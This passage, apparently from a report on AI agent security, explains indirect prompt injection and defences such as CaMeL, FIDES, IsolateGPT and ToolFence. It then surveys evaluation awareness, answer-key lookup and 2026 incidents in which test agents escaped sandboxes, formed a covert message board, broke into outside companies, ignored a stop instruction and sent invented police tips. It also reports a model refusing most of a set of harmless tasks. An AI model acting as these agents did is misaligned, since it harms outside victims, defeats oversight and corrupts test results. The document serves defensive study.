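Suppose the developer of the billing program also has an agent that handles email. The developer asks it to summarize this week's emails about the program and send the summary to a manager. An attacker wrote one of those emails and included an instruction to forward the newest invoice to an outside address. The agent needs to read the inbox and send email for this task, so the sandbox permits both. The allowlist includes the mail server, and the credential broker attaches a valid token to whatever the agent sends. If the agent follows the attacker's instruction, the invoice leaves the company even though all of these controls work as designed.

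Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the instruction in material the agent reads instead of typing it into the prompt. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which specially written emails could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

### One stream of text

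The harness adds the developer's request and the text of the emails to the same list of messages, *M*, and converts the list into a single string before each call to the model. Markers in the string show which parts came from the user and which came from a tool. Training can teach a model to treat these parts differently, but doesn't guarantee that it will. A database, by contrast, can receive a command and a customer's name through separate inputs, which prevents it from running the name as a command.

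A stronger sandbox around the agent doesn't change this. Pirch and colleagues examined four assistants, including one that runs inside a secure wrapper, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into one model context.

Developers also mark untrusted text so that it stands out, filter suspicious passages, and train models to ignore instructions in tool results. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out. Chhabra and colleagues cite attackers who adapted their text to each of eight defences and succeeded about half the time.

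### Two models with different access

Simon Willison proposed a different arrangement in 2023. A privileged model receives the developer's request and decides which tools to use, but it never reads the emails. A quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as *summary*, and the privileged model can have *summary* sent to the manager without reading it. The attacker's email can still mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot forward an invoice.

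The privileged model can also write the whole plan before any tool returns untrusted text. For the developer's request, the plan is to fetch the emails, summarize them and send the summary, whatever the emails contain. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls such a task data-independent. A request to complete today's tasks from a to-do list is data-dependent. The right actions depend on what the list contains, so a plan written in advance can't cover every possible entry.

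### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the two models with a plan written as code. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how its parts fit together. The developer's request would go through these steps:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarize them and sends the summary to the manager.
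2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the emails. It labels them with their sources and the people who may read them.
3. The interpreter gives the emails to the quarantined model. It stores the summary and records that the summary depends on the emails.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy on the proposed action, its arguments and their labels. The policy is a piece of code that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.
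5. If the policy allows the action, the interpreter sends the email.

The attacker's instruction reaches only the quarantined model. The program has no line that forwards an invoice, so the interpreter never forwards one.

The labels matter when untrusted text supplies part of an action. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a plan reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address there, and sends a note about a meeting to that address. An attacker who posts a false address for Bob can redirect the note without changing the plan. A policy can block sending to any address found in the channel, but this also blocks genuine addresses.

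Untrusted text can also influence a choice that the program already contains. If the program issues a refund whenever a customer reports a double charge, a false report will trigger a refund. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The attacker can select among the actions in the program but can't add new ones.

### Information-flow labels in FIDES

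FIDES, a design from Microsoft, applies labels while the agent works, so the agent can choose its next step after seeing some results. Costa and colleagues give each piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list its permitted readers. When the agent combines *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both are trusted. Its permitted readers are the people who may read both:

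readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose the developer, the manager and an accountant are allowed to read one email, and the developer, the accountant and a supplier are allowed to read another. Only the developer and the accountant may then read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against its policies. An integrity policy might require that only trusted information determine whether to send an email and to whom, while letting the message contain untrusted text. A confidentiality policy allows the email only if every recipient may read its contents. In this example, it would stop the summary from going to the manager, even though the developer asked for it. An engineer could use the integrity policy alone. The agent could then share private information only when trusted instructions led it to, and Costa and colleagues assume such sharing is intentional.

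Once an ordinary agent reads an email labelled untrusted, everything it decides afterwards depends on that email, so the integrity policy blocks its later actions. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted values in named variables, as in the two-model design, so that the planning model sees only the trusted values.

If the planner needs information about the hidden text, it can query a quarantined model and limit the possible answers. For example, it can check whether any email contains a meeting request and allow only "yes" or "no". A single "yes" is too short to contain an instruction. The attacker can still cause a wrong answer, and every further question lets in more information. Twenty yes-or-no answers have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations.

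### What FIDES costs on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, pairs 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the number of successful attacks, excluding cases they considered harmless or wrongly scored, and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

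| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Policy checks stopped the attacks even on the basic agent, so the main benefit of FIDES is recovering some of the usefulness lost to the checks. With checks on, usefulness across the four environments averaged 50% for FIDES and 42% for the basic agent, compared with 84% for the basic agent without checks. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 34 percentage points.

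A stronger model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES came within 6.3 points of the basic agent, but that was without the policy checks that stop the attacks. With the checks on, switching from GPT-4o to o1 raised FIDES's success on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. The gap also narrowed under attack, when the basic agent with GPT-4o completed an average of 72% of tasks and FIDES with checks stayed at about 50%.

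Many of the failures were intentional. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity policy is meant to prevent. The researchers count more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks as data-dependent, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks.

The zero in the table also depends on how Costa and colleagues set up the test. They marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels covered every attack in advance, but nobody has a list of the attacks a real inbox will receive. The cases they removed included attacks that only changed the wording of a message. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks.

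### CaMeL with newer models

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on models released up to 2026. They adapted AgentDojo so that one agent received the request and passed parts of it to specialized agents. They ran 949 combinations of task and attack for each model. They used no policies, so the results measure only the separation of planning from reading.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL or attacks | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
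|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still worked, one agent had passed untrusted text to another as part of an instruction.

The researchers' fullest test of usefulness was AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered task success there by an average of 21.6 percentage points overall, and by an average of 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models tested. These two models also lost much less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did on the adapted AgentDojo tasks.

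Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for data it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's reply from the reply itself, but with CaMeL someone has to describe the format of every reply in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these descriptions before their tests.

Almost none of the attacks succeeded against the two strongest models even without CaMeL. This is weak evidence that those models don't need it, because the attacks in the test were fixed and a real attacker can keep trying new ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large trial in which people adapted their attacks and succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model.

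Excessive caution may also partly explain Fable 5's low rate. The paper reports that Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. That would cap its success at 46%, but the table lists 69.1%. The refusals may come from other runs, or the scoring may have given credit for some of them.

### Separate applications in IsolateGPT

An assistant may also connect to applications from many companies, and one of those applications may be hostile. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each application its own process, memory and copy of the model, together called a spoke. A trusted hub receives the user's request and chooses the applications. Spokes can communicate only through the hub. Ordinary software relays their messages in fixed formats, and the user approves the exchange.

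In one demonstration, a user asked for the cheaper of two rides, and one ride company's application instructed the model to add $10 to its rival's fare. The attack worked when both applications shared a model, but not when each had its own. Separation also prevented an accidental leak. When a flight-booking application requested "personal information", the shared assistant gave it details of the user's heart surgery from an earlier medical booking. IsolateGPT required the user's permission to share those details, which the user refused.

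Wu and colleagues also ran a larger test of 1,598 attacks, using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached a request for the user's permission, and the hub added a warning to every one of these requests. The researchers didn't measure how users responded. If users approved 93% of these requests, the rate at which they approved prompts in Anthropic's figures, about 7% of the attacks would succeed. The warnings should make users more careful, but nobody knows by how much.

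On a separate set of ordinary requests, isolation didn't reduce correctness. The versions with and without isolation both got every request right when it involved one application or several independent ones, and both scored 0.95 out of 1 when applications had to work together. For about three quarters of the requests, isolation added less than 30% to the running time.

IsolateGPT doesn't try to prevent prompt injection within a single application. The developer's agent reads and sends email through the same application, so the attacker's message could still take control of the agent. IsolateGPT's remaining protection is to ask the user before any irreversible action, such as sending an email.

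### Checking plans early and adding permissions later

CaMeL checks each action just before performing it, so it may discover a forbidden step only after a long run. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before the first tool call. It converts the program into a diagram of possible states and uses a standard verification tool to test rules such as:

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

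AG means "at every point on every possible path", so the rule requires that whenever the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted text. If some path breaks a rule, the tool returns that path and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, for example that the agent closes every support ticket it opens. It simplifies loops to check them, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

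*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) is more flexible. It uses a model to turn the user's request into a list of permissions before the agent reads anything untrusted. Each permission covers a tool, the allowed sources of its arguments and how often the agent may use it. The agent then works in its usual loop, and ordinary software checks every call. If the developer asks the agent to pay the supplier named in a particular bill, ToolFence allows a payment to the account in that bill but blocks a payment of the same amount to an account mentioned in someone else's email.

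If the agent needs a permission that isn't on the list, a separate model decides whether the request justifies it. This helps when a task requires a step nobody could have foreseen, such as searching a cloud drive for a file before attaching it. Li and colleagues describe a website that emails a one-time code and tells the user to enter it on another page. The agent has to follow this instruction to log in, so a design that ignored all instructions in tool results would fail.

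With the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0% and lowered task success without attacks by 2.0 percentage points. On a subset of runs, agents with ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as unprotected agents, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. ToolFence's own designers reported these figures. ToolFence's protection is less certain than CaMeL's because a model can add permissions during the task, and the agent asking for them may already have read hostile text.

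### What the designs guarantee

Peters-Gill and colleagues define CaMeL's central guarantee, which they call control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. However persuasive the hostile text is, it can't change the plan, because the planning model never reads it. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

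- The request is trustworthy. If the developer pastes an attacker's text into the prompt, as the employee did in Anthropic's February test, the privileged model reads it as an instruction.
- The tool descriptions are trustworthy. The privileged model reads these too, and an outside supplier may have written them.
- Untrusted text keeps its label wherever it goes. An agent that saves an email to its notes and later loads them as trusted has lost the protection.
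- The interpreter and the policy code work correctly.

The policies in FIDES and CaMeL also limit where data can go, but only if they are well written. If a policy lets the agent send invoices to any address at the company, an attacker with a stolen staff account could still receive one. A policy that is too strict blocks useful work, and users may demand exceptions. Nikolaou and colleagues let a model translate rules from plain English into logic, which saves effort, but the model could make a mistake that the verification tool would then enforce.

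FIDES also doesn't prevent leaks through the agent's choice of actions. If the agent posts a public notice only when a confidential email reports a security fault, anyone who sees the notice can infer what the email said.

None of these designs can check whether a statement is true. The attacker could claim in the email that all invoices have been paid, and the quarantined model might repeat this in the summary. Costa and colleagues describe an email that causes an empty summary. The manager would receive either summary at the right address, by an approved route, and might act on it.

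The planning model can also make a bad decision without breaking a rule. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a bank password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the untrusted transaction descriptions, so the model judged only by amounts and dates. It guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password, which AgentDojo scored as a success.

### When the lost flexibility is acceptable

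Whether a fixed plan is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. Suppose the plan makes an agent fail 13 more tasks in every 100, and a person needs ten minutes to do each one by hand. The plan then adds 130 minutes of work per 100 tasks. Suppose also that one task in 1,000 contains a hostile instruction, and that 1.5% of these instructions would succeed against an unprotected agent. The plan then prevents 0.0015 successful attacks per 100 tasks, so it is worthwhile only if a successful attack would do more harm than losing about 1,400 hours of work. If attackers adapt and succeed half the time, the threshold drops to about 43 hours. Fraudulent payments or stolen customer records could easily do more harm than that.

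A fixed plan suits the weekly summary, because the steps never change and the developer sets the recipient, but it doesn't suit answering customers' emails, because each customer may need something different. For the emails, an engineer could let a quarantined model choose from a short list of actions, such as resending a receipt to the address on file or passing the email to a person. An attacker could then trigger an unnecessary receipt, but couldn't have someone else's invoice sent to an outside address.

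## Does isolation change what a test measures?

The attack rates for FIDES and CaMeL come from AgentDojo, which uses simulated inboxes and bank accounts. The test is safe because no money moves when an attack succeeds, and repeatable because every agent reads the same emails. But isolating a test more makes it less like real work, and an agent may behave differently in a real inbox.

When a laboratory uses the billing repair as a test, it may cut the internet connection, invent the company, freeze the date and remove the project's history. The agent may then do worse because it can't read the release notes, or it may recognise the test from details that don't fit. Researchers measure separately whether a model can identify a test when asked, whether it mentions the possibility unprompted, and whether it then behaves differently.

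### Identifying a test when asked

In 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use, and asked nine models to identify which came from tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports the scores, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On transcripts of agents at work, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 and the human reviewers scored 0.996. On ordinary chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and the human reviewers scored 0.81.

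All the models guessed "test" too often. That mistake can be dangerous outside the laboratory, because an agent that mistakes real systems for simulated ones has less reason to be careful. In some 2026 incidents, the prompt described a simulation but the agent could reach real systems.

Asking a model whether it is being tested can prompt it to look for signs of a test that it would otherwise have ignored. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking afterwards doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the test during the original task.

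### Mentioning a test unprompted

Researchers can also search a model's replies and written reasoning for remarks about testing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) did this for the UK government's AI Security Institute. It gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases.

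Mentioning a possible test doesn't show that a model has decided it is in one. The models often raised the possibility and later worked as if the job were real. Not mentioning a test is also weak evidence that a model didn't suspect one. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

Those models date from 2025, and evaluation awareness has since spread. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from showing almost none to nearly matching US models within a few months.

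A test can become unusable if the model often recognises it as a test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's reasons for withholding the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often said that it was being tested, and all the tests were variants of three scenarios. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised tests without saying so.

### When suspicion changes behaviour

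Recognition distorts a result only if the model acts on it. Let *s* be the share of runs in which an agent suspects a test, and *f* the share in which it breaks a rule. If suspicion is the only relevant difference between the test and real use, then:

*f*(test) − *f*(real) = [*s*(test) − *s*(real)] × [*f*(suspecting) − *f*(not suspecting)]

Suppose an agent suspects a test in 80% of test runs and 10% of real ones. It breaks a rule in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. Its failure rate is then 3.6% in test runs and 9.2% in real ones. If the agent behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, the two rates would match.

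The simplest experiment changes what the prompt tells the model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a test environment with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

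peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison used a single environment. Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with weaknesses in its scoring, so its good record on honeypots may partly reflect an ability to recognise them.

In another method, called steering, researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with recognising tests and suppress it while the model runs. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that this made Opus 4.6 modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects in other tests. The model may therefore be somewhat less safe in real use than its test results suggest. Anthropic offers another possible explanation, that the model spots misuse partly by considering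 whether it is being tested, in which case it would do the same in real use.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern. Steering increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. These experiments can't establish the rate of misbehaviour in real use, because steering may leave some recognition of the test in place or disturb other parts of the model's reasoning.

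Anthropic reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states represented the situation as a test and connected this to a specific choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic doesn't report whether this awareness made the choices safer or less safe, or by how much.

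Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that encouraged cheating. The model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but it would help when the prompt said its work would be graded and the environment contained a visible grader. Few models have had such training, but the case shows that awareness of a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is.

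### Guessing the purpose of a test

OpenAI found that its models did worse in a safety test than in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' results in a test of whether agents respect warnings with their decisions in similar real situations, taken from anonymised Codex records. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model had a lower success rate in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

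The models mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect the warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, perhaps because they mistook genuine warnings for an attacker's text.

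Agents might guess the objective correctly more often in easier cases, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed the prompts. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the right objective raised success substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that a model's idea of the objective affects its score, but it doesn't prove that wrong guesses caused the whole gap between the test and real use. The real cases matched the test only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

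The single line that Fable 5.2 responded to described a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", which hints at the objective as well as mentioning a test. That hint may explain why Fable 5.2's response seems to conflict with this result. An experiment that varied the hint and the mention of a test separately on the same model could show whether it does.

### Making a test look real

Souly and colleagues tried to remove the signs that a model could use to recognize a test. They started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and writes the tool replies for the model under test. Petri sometimes produced suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake replies. The researchers studied how Claude Code works, then gave the simulation the same kinds of tools and a detailed system prompt.

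To check the result, they took records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, summarised the tasks and ran them again in the simulation. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. Models also mentioned testing unprompted less often in the simulation than in the original Petri.

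The comparison was flawed because all the real transcripts came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated transcripts it had produced itself. Differences in writing style could have raised or lowered the models' accuracy. Accuracy below chance might also mean that a model detected a difference but misinterpreted it.

The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high. Better tool replies can't remove that cue, but it doesn't necessarily invalidate the test, since a real job with such high stakes might look equally suspicious to the model. Souly and colleagues confirmed no sabotage by any model, so their experiment can't show whether greater realism would change how often it happens.

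Test environments also become less convincing as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as a problem with fixed tests, and Infobae reports the company's warning that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Stronger models are better at noticing inconsistent tool replies, invented data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction.

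### When the answers are online

Connecting a test to the live internet makes it more realistic but can let the agent find the answers. The US standards institute NIST calls internet access a common cause of contamination during a test. This contamination can happen even when the test is too new for its answers to have been in the model's training data.

Coding tests built from old public bugs are especially vulnerable to agents looking up the answers, because the fixes are already published. Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the agent found the published fix on the web in 57% of attempts and in the project's history in 9%. Cursor then removed the history and blocked all network access except to package registries.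 Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Opus 4.8 could probably have solved most of the tasks on which it copied a known repair without looking up the answer. Cursor's auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as copied, which accounts for about 55 points of the 87.1. The score fell by only 14 points in the closed environment, so about three quarters of those tasks seem to have been within its ability, if the drop came only from losing access to known repairs. The closed environment also blocked documentation that an agent could legitimately use, which may have affected the score too.

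Open access can also exaggerate the improvement from one model to the next. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar set of tasks in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access and by 6.0 points without it. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point when Cursor closed the environment, so the lead shrank mainly because Opus 4.8's score fell.

Flaws in the simulation can lead an agent to search for existing answers. In one of Cursor's tests, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the installed version of the program already contained the fix. The agent concluded that someone had solved the problem and began searching for the solution.

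Contamination affects scores less when few answers are online. *Search-Time Data Contamination*, by Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), found that search agents reached published answers for about 3% of the questions in three widely used tests. Even if an agent would have failed all of these questions without the published answers, its overall score would fall by only about 3 percentage points.

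A model that keeps trying can still find answers that an ordinary search would miss. According to The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions*, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a web-research test called BrowseComp and obtained the answer key. When Anthropic later found three more improper solutions and marked them wrong, the model's best score without helper agents fell only slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%.

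Live websites also make results harder to compare. If a laboratory tests one model in March and another in June, pages published between the two tests may make the questions easier for the second model. Testing both models in the same week reduces the problem, but another laboratory still can't repeat the test exactly at a later date.

### Choosing a test for the question

| Environment | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
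|---|---|---|
| Recorded websites | Which model makes better use of the same pages? | How an agent copes with new or changing pages |
| Simulated services | What might an agent do in a situation too rare or dangerous to try for real? | How often the situation arises, and whether suspicion affected the result |
| Replayed deployment data | How would a new model respond to requests that people have already made? | What follows if it takes a step that is not in the record |
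| Monitored real use | How often does the agent fail in its actual work? | Failures the monitor misses, and situations that have not yet arisen |

Recorded pages are the best choice for comparing two models on the billing repair, because the laboratory can include the library's documentation and leave out the published repair. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a stricter arrangement with no network access, in which the evaluators also delete any project history later than the original fault report. To test how well an agent searches the web, the laboratory needs live access and a fault that nobody has repaired publicly. Jain prefers tests built from private projects for this reason.

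With a simulated payment service, the laboratory can test whether an agent would issue an unauthorized refund. It can run the scenario with different statements about its purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did, to see how much the agent's beliefs affect the result. The laboratory can also use another model to search for weaknesses. OpenAI's auditing agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is, because the auditors look for the circumstances that cause it.

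Replaying real requests gives a more typical mix of tasks. But if the new model opens a file that the old one never read, someone has to simulate the reply. OpenAI warns that errors in these replies can reveal the simulation even when the conversation is real.

Monitoring real use also finds failures that a test's designer might not have imagined. In one case inside OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too.

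Detecting rare failures takes a lot of monitoring. If an agent fails in 0.3% of sessions, 1,000 independent sessions still have about a 5% chance of containing no failures (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). An agent with no failures in 1,000 sessions could therefore still fail in as many as 300 of the next 100,000. Monitoring may also detect a failure only after it has done damage, so the agent needs a working sandbox during the trial.

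## Have sandboxes held in practice?

In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly reached real systems that their sandboxes should have blocked. Some agents broke through a working boundary, while others had an open connection from the start because nobody had put the boundary in place. An outside victim can't tell these failures apart, but only the first kind is evidence of how strong a sandbox is.

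### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in separate containers and installed software from a local mirror, a package server that could itself reach the internet.

Agents got past this boundary through previously unknown flaws in the package server. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, partly through a publicly known flaw in a Linux kernel. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

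OpenAI also meant to keep most of these agents apart from one another, but it never properly enforced that separation. It gave them a shared password for installing packages, and the password also let them leave files on the server. In May the agents began using those files as a message board, which made the server a covert channel even though its software had no flaw.

Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI preparing METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and the attack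 grew out of that effort. OpenAI chose the dates, so the figures leave out the board's first eight weeks.

The agents gained nothing from it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the answer the test required, but kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer also checked how they had found it.

### The warnings before the attack

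OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July incident were unaware of how significant this was |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
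| 5 July | Agents with administrator control of the package server, after their traffic had crashed it | Took the server offline, closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the server's credentials | Stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents first reached the internet through the package server on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to shut down the tests. A team noticed at about the time it happened. Most of the delay came after people had seen signs of trouble and either underestimated them or failed to get them to the right people.

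Despite the first repair, agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after testing resumed. Closing the original gap also didn't stop agents running a different model, which on 19 July found credentials that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

The second repair went much further. OpenAI stopped the test, rebuilt the affected systems and removed the package server from this research environment. It required every workload there to run in a microVM and at first blocked all their outbound network access. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack.

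### Why the agents kept trying

The first known escape attempt happened during a task that isolation had made impossible. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete using files stored on the web, but the agent had no web access. After a long search for a solution, it attacked the package server, one of the few tools it had, but the attack failed.

Impossible or very hard tasks mattered in July too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Cutting a channel that a task needs can therefore give an agent a reason to attack the boundary, unless it can report that it is stuck and stop.

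Training probably made this worse. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the research model had increasingly rewarded agents for probing their tools and network for ways to cheat. Unauthorized messages between agents also became more common over a training run. The model had trained while the message board and the unintended internet access existed, so gaps in the sandbox may have taught it to look for such gaps, although OpenAI says only that the training may have contributed.

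### Boundaries that were never in place

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic did not find them until 23 and 24 July. The two organizations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

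The agents were supposed to attack fictional companies on a closed network, and were told in their prompt that they had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. One model took credentials and had access to several hundred rows of a real company's database. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third compromised one company's web application.

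The false statement in the prompt made the missing boundary more dangerous, because the agents mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, and recognised that publishing the package would then be an attack. It rejected that possibility partly because the computers showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment.

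Of the other two models, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attacks after recognising that the target was real, while an unreleased model stopped once it concluded that it had reached a real company. Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better conduct in newer models but warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It says checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of the problem. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026), Anthropic had added real-time monitoring, hardened sandboxes and stricter controls on training by September.

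OpenAI had a smaller configuration failure on 20 September. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a settings error gave a research model limited internet access during training, and the model contacted an outside chatbot. Most of the boundary was still in place. A second model monitoring the run caught the activity. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

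### Misusing permitted access

Anthropic's next review covered agents allowed to use the web. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes the results, which Anthropic published on 9 October. One model got an error from a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in it and ran commands on the university's server. Another submitted an online form after being told to stop before that step. In a separate run, an agent sent police a tip containing invented information, and the recipient's system flagged the tip as spam. Some agents also got around limits in the tools that gave them web access.

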